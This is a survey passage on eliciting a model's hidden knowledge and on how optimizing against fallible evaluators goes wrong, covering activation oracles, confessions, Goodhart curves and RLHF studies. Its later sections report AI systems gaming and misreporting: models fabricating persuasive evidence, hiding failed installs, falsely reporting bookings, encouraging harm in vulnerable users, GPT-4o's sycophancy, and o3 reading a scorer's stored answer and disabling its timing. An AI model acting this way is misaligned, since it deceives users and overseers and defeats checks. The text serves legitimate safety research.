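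Wen and colleagues then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which reached a score of 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels, but nobody has such a server for questions that people can't answer. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspected this was because they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, not because the method could not work.

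Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models. Some used no labels. Another depended on a probe generalizing from easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, much as the SmartVault's owner trains the reporter on easy scenes. In one task, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a school math problem from two options. When the prompt included a character agreeing with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions changed most scores by less than 5 points.

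On a set of political statements, nearly every method tracked a statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues concluded that the methods mostly find whatever feature is most prominent in the model. They did not study scheming models, which might interfere with the methods on purpose, so the failures did not depend on scheming.

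### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in words about another model's activations, whereas a probe outputs a number. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle from a copy of the model it would read. They ran the original model on a text, recorded its activations and added them to the copy's own activations at placeholder positions in a prompt. The rest of the prompt was a question, such as whether the text was positive in tone. They used about a million examples to train the copy to answer questions about a chatbot's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after the recorded activations.

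An oracle could do well on much of this training by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as a careful reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. It closely resembles human simulation, because the answer depends only on what an observer could see.

To test for more than that, Karvonen and colleagues used models with secrets that no one could work out from the prompt alone. The models came from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). Some of them gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. A simulator of someone who had read only the prompt would not have done so well. However, the most effective technique that Cywiński and colleagues tried did not involve reading activations. They wrote the start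 of a reply and let the model finish it.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined earlier methods of the same kind. They define "privileged information" as information available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They took questions from existing evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, and gave the reader model only the text, without activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this reader was right 64% of the time, the same as a reader trained on activations. With Ministral 8B, the text-only reader did better, 68% to 61%. High scores on those evaluations were therefore not evidence that the readers had learned anything from the activations beyond what was in the text.

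Li and colleagues then invented people with favorite foods, sports and other attributes, and trained the target model, but not the reader, on these facts. Both methods they tested scored 0% on all six attributes. They also did the reverse, training the reader on the facts but not the target. A faithful reader should have failed because the target didn't contain the facts, but accuracy ranged from 12% to 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing may explain the lowest scores. The higher scores suggest that the reader used the names to recall facts from its own training.

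Broader training helps somewhat. On a similar test with invented people, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles scored about 14% with open models (up from 5% without oracle training) and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked open-ended questions about these people, the open models answered more than 80% correctly, so the oracles missed most of what the models could report.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tasks in which reconstructing the text can't help. The oracles had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, and to identify what was confusing a model about a puzzle with missing information. They also had to tell whether a model's reasoning, which never mentioned the user, was an excuse for agreeing with the user. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three. On topics that Chinese models censor,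 the oracle's answers mostly came from its own training. The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training, such as noticing that researchers had altered the activations.

A user can't rely on an oracle's stated confidence either. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli (2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task and found that their stated confidence figures were useless. Agreement among twenty sampled answers was much more informative. But a human simulator would also give consistent answers to questions that fool people, so agreement alone doesn't show that an oracle is reading the model's knowledge.

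### Descriptions without human labels

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that does not need correct answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, one that turns an activation h into a written description z and another that turns z back into an activation R(z). Training minimizes the average squared distance between h and R(z). Anthropic explained that because nobody knows what the activation encodes, nobody can check a description directly, so the developers treat a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction.

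This doesn't directly reward the NLA for matching a labeler's beliefs. But a description can help reconstruct an activation without being true in every detail. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated monitor compared the true description of an activation with alternatives. It favored the true one in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of different activations, but in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent descriptions that changed one, two or four claims to false ones. So a description can identify the right activation and still be wrong about the one fact an auditor needs, such as whether the diamond is in the vault.

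Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to confirm descriptions by changing the activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, turned both versions back into activations, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which shows that the edited text corresponds to something that affects the output. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because pushing the model toward "mouse" might produce that word whatever the model had planned.

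*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the best evidence that NLAs can bring out knowledge a model can't state. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from random points in the text. Across 32 wordings of the question, it was almost always more accurate with the descriptions. A reporter that gave only what Qwen3-8B could conclude from reading the text would not have produced this result.

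The result could still have come from a simulator of a better reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a sufficiently skilled reader could use. NLA training may have taught the describer to notice them. One way to check would be to train a model similarly to describe texts, but without activations, and see whether its descriptions help as much.

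Bazzani and Mossing also added a short final phase of training in which a language model checked claims against the text where it could, rewarding true ones and penalizing false ones. These checkable claims became substantially more accurate. Claims about the model's hidden beliefs may not have improved, because the grading didn't cover them. When this phase ran longer, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

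Activation readers have so far been little help in studying everyday behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behavior in real conversations and measured how it changed when they edited the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30. An AI agent then had to predict which edits would matter. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, NLAs or a third kind of activation reader than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never that one caused the other.

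### Asking models about themselves

A model might be able to report on itself without another model reading its activations. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' direct predictions of their own behavior in described situations correlated at only 0.04 with what they did, and that the models understated their harmful behavior. Predictions about AI assistants in general correlated better, at 0.16. The slight accuracy of the self-predictions may therefore have come from common knowledge about AI systems, which an outside observer could also have used.

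*Would this change your answer?* tested this more directly. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about how their own answers changed after edits to the prompt, and separately on the same kind of data about the other model. If a model could access its own internals, it should have predicted itself better than the other model could, but neither did. In related experiments, training made models much better at predicting themselves, but only about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. All of this improvement could therefore come from evidence available to an outside observer.

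OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from the quality of the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that follows its answer with a confession, which lists what the answer should have done and whether it did. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the answer.

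The idea is that an honest confession is easier to produce than a good answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so trying to fool the grader gets more reward on average. If a false confession would also succeed 50% of the time, an honest one gets more reward as long as the judge accepts it more often than that. This is likely if the confession points to a specific fault the judge can check.

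In one experiment, a weak judge graded both answers and confessions on tasks that required a specific number of words in each sentence. The model learned to write the required number, such as "(12)", after a sentence even when the real count was different. The judge caught fewer violations as training went on, but the confessions became nearly 100% accurate.

A reporter that simulated the judge's beliefs about the answer would have reported success whenever the false counts fooled the judge, so the result is evidence against that kind of reporter. It doesn't rule out a reporter that says what the judge would accept after reading the confession, because even a judge who is bad at counting can check a sentence once someone points out the problem. To rule that out, the experiment would have to include faults that the judge can't verify even after reading the confession.

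Barak and colleagues also found that models confessed less reliably when they had failed through confusion than when they had misbehaved on purpose. This doesn't help tell the two kinds of reporter apart, since even an honest one can't report a mistake the model hasn't noticed. It would be more useful to test whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's. Barak and colleagues proposed this test but had not yet run it.

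### A test for telling the reporters apart

A developer can combine these controls. The main test uses questions that the labelers get wrong but the model can answer, and whose true answers were not used in training or in choosing the method. The developer should first confirm that the model has the information by showing that its other behavior depends on it. The secret-word models meet this condition, since they couldn't give good hints without information about the word.

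| Comparison | Result if the reporter reads the model's knowledge | Result if it gives an observer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's answers and labelers' answers, on questions that fool the labelers | Reporter is usually right | Reporter repeats the labelers' mistakes |
| The reporter with activations, and the same reader with only the text | Much better with activations | About the same |
| Activations from two models given the same text, only one of which knows the answer | Answer changes with the model | Answer stays the same |
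| The reporter, and a stronger model that sees only the text | Reporter gets some questions right that the stronger model can't | Reporter has no such advantage |

With 50 yes-or-no questions of the main kind, a translator should get nearly all right and a simulator nearly none. A score near 25 would suggest that the reporter is guessing or switching between the truth and what humans believe. The comparison between two models addresses the problem Li and colleagues found, in which a reader answers from its own knowledge. If the reporter beats the labelers but not the stronger model reading the text, it may be simulating a better-informed observer.

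Failing the main test is strong evidence against a reporter if the model had the information, but passing is weaker evidence for it. Someone has to know the true answers to score the test, so it can only include questions that some observer can answer. A reporter that simulates the best-informed observer would therefore pass, but fail on a plan that nobody understands. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because the developer has no true answers to compare with the reporter's.

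A developer can get somewhat better evidence by testing in stages. They might train the reporter on labels from people without special tools, then test it on questions that only experts can answer, and then on questions that experts can answer only after a long investigation. If the reporter stays accurate throughout, it is more plausible that it isn't simply simulating an observer at one of those levels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a training method along these lines. The method tells the model how good the evaluator is, varies this during training, and asks for answers suited to an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. Here too, developers can't tell from questions people can check whether the model takes "ideal" to mean someone who knows what it knows or merely the best human expert.

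## How ordinary optimization finds an evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator that misjudges very few answers can still do a lot of harm, because developers seldom use a random sample of a model's answers. They pick the answers that score well, or train the model to produce more like them. Either way, the answers they end up with differ from the ones they used to measure the evaluator's accuracy.

Suppose a model writes candidate answers to a question and 99% of them are correct. The other 1% are wrong, but the evaluator mistakes some flaw in them for a strength and scores them above every correct answer. A developer who checks the evaluator on random answers will find that it is nearly always right. The developer then uses best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n independent candidates and the one with the highest score is kept. If any of the n candidates is wrong, a wrong answer is selected.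 The chance that all n are correct is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of selecting a wrong answer is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance that the chosen answer is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The model didn't intend any of these candidates to deceive. It wrote the 500th in the same way as the first, and the evaluator made the same kind of mistake throughout, so only the amount of selection changed. If the evaluator had instead underrated 1% of the correct answers, this would have done almost no damage, because the developer would have used one of the others.

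*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulated robots. Reward hacking means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. The robot's model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a verifier predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects, and applied a rule that rejected every sequence the verifier predicted to be unsafe. Across the same decision points, the rule still picked an unsafe sequence 95 times when choosing among five candidates and 161 times when choosing among 75.

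Going from one candidate to 75 still helped a little overall, reducing the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1% across all 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error. With a perfect verifier, the share fell to 4.5%. The trend reversed in some groups of tasks, which the researchers singled out because the effect was strong there. In one group, the robot completed 82% of runs safely with 30 candidates and 70% with 75.

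### Why a low average error is not enough

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how bad this can get. They considered a reward model, which is a model that scores answers, and let ε² be its average squared error on answers that the language model ordinarily gives. Regret here is the shortfall from some good alternative way of choosing answers. Leaving out constant factors, they showed that the regret of best-of-N is at most about

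A/N + √(Nε²),

where A is larger if the language model seldom produces good answers. The A/N term shrinks as N grows because a larger batch is more likely to include a good answer. The other term grows because a larger batch is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates.

The square root comes from a bound on the squared error. Best-of-N can only choose from the N candidates, so it can make any answer at most N times as likely as before. The average squared error on chosen answers is therefore at most Nε², and the average size of the error is at most √(Nε²). In the example above, if correct answers are worth 1, wrong ones are worth 0 and the evaluator gives both about 1, then ε² is 0.01. With 100 candidates, the bound reaches 1, which is the entire scale.

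Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret grows like √(Nε²), apart from logarithmic factors, so the upper bound isn't too pessimistic there. A low but nonzero average error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret after enough selection. The researchers saw the same pattern on grade-school math problems, where accuracy first rose and then fell as they increased N.

### Goodhart's law and the over-optimization curve

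Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

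They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.2 for n = 500, in units called nats. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

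where α and β depend on the proxy. Reinforcement learning trains a model by making its high-scoring outputs more likely. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β, although the proxy's score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

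Several things can separate a proxy from true quality. The mildest is independent noise, which causes what researchers call regressional Goodhart. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range where the proxy was accurate. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to favor length and keeps favoring it even when answers are far too long. In causal Goodhart, length and quality are correlated only because they share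 a cause, such as how much the writer knows, so making an answer longer doesn't improve it.

Adversarial Goodhart, in which a model actively manipulates the proxy, is the only kind of Goodhart effect that resembles scheming. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models were capable of it, so their curves show quality falling under optimization without any scheming. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could manipulate a proxy.

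Later research has mostly supported the shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proved that under best-of-n and some similar methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It often rises and then falls, but it can also rise or fall throughout.

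Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of more training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The greatest achievable gain in quality grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Their model assumes that the quality of answers is normally distributed and that the developer learns nothing from a comparison about answers outside it. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the developer can do no better than choose the best of those, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log m). In the simplest version of their bound, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%. The rule closely fitted the peak scores in experiments over that range, which again used a large reward model in place of people.

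### Random errors and systematic errors

More data can average out an evaluator's random errors, but not its systematic ones. An error is random if another label could easily have come out differently, and systematic if the evaluator would make it again. Suppose each label on a pair of answers is independently wrong a third of the time. The majority of 101 such labels is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But if all the raters make the same systematic error on that pair, the majority is wrong no matter how many labels are collected.

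Aouad and colleagues tested random errors by adding noise that changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels. The gain still grew roughly as √(log M), though the fit was a little looser. They didn't test labels that were wrong in a consistent direction.

Random errors average out only if the developer averages repeated scores before selecting a candidate. A developer who scores each candidate once and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick a candidate whose score was raised by random error. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The noise in Khattar and colleagues' robot experiment was random, but extra candidates still led to more unsafe choices. Likewise, a reward model trained on too few noisy labels makes consistent mistakes, which optimization can exploit until the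 developer adds more data.

Partial observation is an important source of systematic error. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an AI for a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs-up. A thousand other users who saw the same thing would probably do so too.

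*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. In its model, raters see observations of what an AI did, form beliefs about what really happened, and prefer whichever course of events seems better. The paper shows that even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary training favors the behavior that raters would judge best on average, which may not be the behavior with the highest average true value.

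In one example, an AI installs software while a rater reads a log. A failed installation is worth −5, or −6 if the AI hides the error message, and not trying to install anything is worth 0. If the log contains no message, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The rater therefore values a log without a message at −0.6 and a log with an error message at −5. Training on these ratings teaches the AI to hide failures, even though a hidden failure is worse than a reported one.

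Their main theorem applies when each situation always produces the same observation and the behavior that looks best differs from the behavior that is best. J_obs − J equals the average amount by which raters overestimate the AI minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. Training selects the behavior that looks best, which has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best behavior, so this difference must be larger. Raters therefore either overestimate the AI more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which they call overjustification. In overjustification, the AI gives up real value to make a better impression, for instance by filling the log with details that the user doesn't want. Deceptive inflation is "deceptive" because of its effect on people's beliefs, and the AI doesn't need a longer-term plan to produce it.

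A developer who knew exactly what raters believed after each observation could correct for some of their mistakes. In three of four small tests, this correction led to the best behavior where ordinary training had failed. But sometimes raters with different values would give identical feedback, and then even unlimited feedback can't show which values the raters hold.

### Errors with heavy tails

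The damage from optimization also depends on how large the errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that X exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. In this case, a model can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model in KL divergence, without any improvement in average true quality.

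Suppose the chance that a score is too high by more than t is 1/t³, as it might be when scores have no upper limit. Errors above a million then occur in one of every 10¹⁸ answers. If the developer changes the model to give such an answer once in 100,000 times and otherwise behave as before, the average score rises by at least 10, because each of these answers adds more than a million. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.0003 nats. With a larger t and a frequency of 10/t, the divergence is even smaller, but the score still rises by at least 10. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart.

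If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, however, true quality can rise without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty, provided there is no limit to how good an answer can be. Quality may not rise this way if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of quality but is large only for middling answers. Under strong selection, the highest scores go to middling answers with large errors.

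Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the models' scores looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none that would bring a large gain at low divergence. This is some evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. A light tail also doesn't rule out ordinary over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the falling curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depended on quality.

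### What limits the damage

The standard safeguard is a KL penalty, which reduces a model's reward as it moves away from a reference model, usually the one training started from. Apart from heavy tails, its weakness is that it depends on how common an answer was, regardless of whether the answer is good. In the opening example, a model that gives only wrong answers is log(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats from the reference model. A limit of 1 nat would still allow up to 36% wrong answers. If the bad answers had originally been one in a million, the same limit would allow nearly 10%. A model would reach these figures only if the bad answers scored high enough to justify using the whole limit, but the calculation shows that a rare failure can become common even under a small KL limit.

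Huang and colleagues proposed a different penalty, based on chi-squared divergence. It grows in proportion to how many times likelier an answer becomes, whereas a KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. They proved that with this penalty, regret stays below a fixed limit however many candidates the model writes. But to set the best strength for the penalty, a developer has to know how far the reward model's scores are from true quality, and raters with a blind spot would underestimate that gap.

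*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each score, which lowers the scores of answers unlike the reward model's usual inputs. In its experiments, results kept improving as the number of candidates grew, while results from ordinary best-of-n improved and then worsened. The method should help least with bad answers that closely resemble the usual inputs.

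Stopping training early is simpler, and Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect on the gold score as a KL penalty, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. Khalaf and colleagues' result about turning points makes the best stopping point easy to find, but only with a sample of answers that have true scores. If the only available scores come from people who share the evaluator's blind spot, measured quality keeps rising and the developer sees no reason to stop. The best stopping point can also differ between prompts.

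Stopping early also gives up some of the benefit of a capable system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable AI that pursues a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes causes a catastrophe, while random behavior is safe. It also proves that under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimization can do better than none. The catastrophe result assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the others. People and reward models can generalize more than that, so real systems may need less information than the theorem suggests.

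Fresh labels on optimized outputs are useful because optimization concentrates the evaluator's mistakes there. In the opening example, a careful reviewer who reads ten random answers has about a 10% chance of seeing a bad one. If each of the ten is instead the highest-scoring of 500, nearly all will be bad. The developer can then retrain the reward model on the new labels and continue. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k but doesn't change the α term, which includes the loss from independent noise. The fresh labels also have to be right, because a reviewer with the same blind spot as the reward model will confirm its mistakes.

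AI assistance could help people notice what they would otherwise miss, for example by pointing out the hidden error in an installation log or by debating another AI. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the model about what happened, but this requires the model to answer truthfully. Christiano and colleagues' reporter was meant to solve that problem. Dragan considered asking the model what people would want, and found this promising but unreliable. When asked whether to make people merely think they were happy, a model answered no if it had to explain itself and yes if it didn't.

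Even reliable assistance has to improve as optimization increases. If an assistant exposes 90% of the bad answers in the opening example, so that only one candidate in 1,000 can still fool the evaluator, the top-rated of 100 candidates is bad 10% of the time instead of 63%. With 1,000 candidates, the rate returns to 63%.

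## What happens when models are trained against fallible evaluators

Most of the over-optimization experiments used a large reward model in place of people. An answer that fools a reward model may look absurd to a person, who can then reject it. The problem is worse if training also makes bad answers more convincing to people, because they are then less likely to reject them.

### Answers that persuade without being right

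*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human raters. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a standard way to train chatbots against a reward model that imitates people's ratings. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers could check the results of both tasks, because people working without time limits had already determined the correct reading answers and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests.

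The training rewards were weaker than these checks. For the reading test, the researchers tried two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgments of answers in this task and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, a pilot study found that people usually judged code by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded each program for passing its two simplest tests. This reward correlated with individual raters' judgments almost as well as those judgments correlated with one another (0.59, compared with 0.63).

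Raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments. In the reading test, 35 raters could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. In the programming test, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
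|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three runs, so better accuracy explains little of the extra approval. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it shows that the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing.

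Before training, the reading model already made up evidence, but some of it was irrelevant, and the model sometimes argued for both answers. After training, it argued consistently for one answer, and its invented statistics looked authoritative. Training also made the programs harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a rater wrote. In one case, raters could easily find the fault in a program that passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but a program that passed only 26.8% misled them. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes.

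Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the models for actually being correct. The outputs became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because the original rewards were flawed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and disputed the original paper's interpretation of the results. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The model in training saw only the start of the passage. When they asked GPT-4o whether that was enough to settle the question, it answered no in 86% to 88% of cases. A model can't learn to answer correctly under these conditions, and in their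 rerun the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and changed the prompts. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the failure to improve, while the change of model or prompts was enough to stop the decline.

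Wen's team replied that they had deliberately left out the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They also defended cutting the text as common practice outside the largest companies.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human ratings. They found similar cuts in the programming task, where about a third of the problem statements were incomplete and a strict length limit may have encouraged dense code. But the control run also improved correctness in programming, presumably under the same conditions, so these probably don't explain the whole result.

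The published effects are probably larger than a developer would see if its reward model could check the answers, and they don't show that RLHF misleads people by default. But the two sets of results suggest that a lot depends on what the evaluator knows. Training made the answers more accurate when the reward model had the passage, but without it, training produced arguments that misled people who had the passage and only three minutes to use it. A developer whose raters can't fully check a model's work is in a position more like the original experiment's.

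Wen and colleagues also tried a probe for detecting bad code on their programming model, and it did little better than guessing. The same probe was almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code. So a method that catches planted deception may miss errors that a model picked up because raters accepted them.

### Manipulating only the users who respond to it

Chandna and colleagues accepted that training a model to win approval can encourage it to mislead people. They thought the danger was greater when a chatbot's own users give the ratings than when paid raters do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using other language models to play the users. They started from a small Llama 3 model whose safety training made it behave acceptably in almost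 every case. In each round, they collected conversations, marked especially good or bad ones with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained the model on them.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and its booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback when told about it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, much as in Dragan's restaurant example. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rated it highly if it agreed. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

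Most people would not reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues tried a mixed population. They described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users gave harmful encouragement good ratings. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage them harmfully while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the model could learn whatever feature distinguished the users who rewarded it.

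Ordinary tests can easily miss this behavior. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, models often scored about the same as before training, even when every user in training rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% of users did, the difference in scores disappeared. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 therapy conversations would include about 20 with vulnerable users, but a benchmark written without them in mind might include none.

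The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought it had worked. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about success and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to recognize as a fault.

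The experiments used simulated users in situations that the researchers chose because they expected trouble, so the results don't show how often such harm would occur in a real product. A model also usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. For typical-case evidence, the most important finding is that the harm can be confined to a small group even though nobody designed the model to target them.

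### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. It thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

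Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which compared the ratings and behavior of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy.

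OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because of a vague impression. It released the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over behavior problems even when the A/B results are good.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it and the new reward measured much the same thing, whether users liked the answers. A larger test would have had the same problem. Only the expert testers provided evidence from a different source. Several changes went in at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. But the company had many ordinary tests and still released a model that those tests had assessed incorrectly, with no suggestion that the model had tried to pass them.

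### Reward hacking in frontier models

Programs that score a model's work are fallible too. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3 behaved on programming and AI research tasks. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, asked o3 to make a calculation run faster. o3's code searched the scoring program's memory for the answer that program had already computed, and returned it instead of doing the calculation. The code also disabled a step needed to time it correctly.

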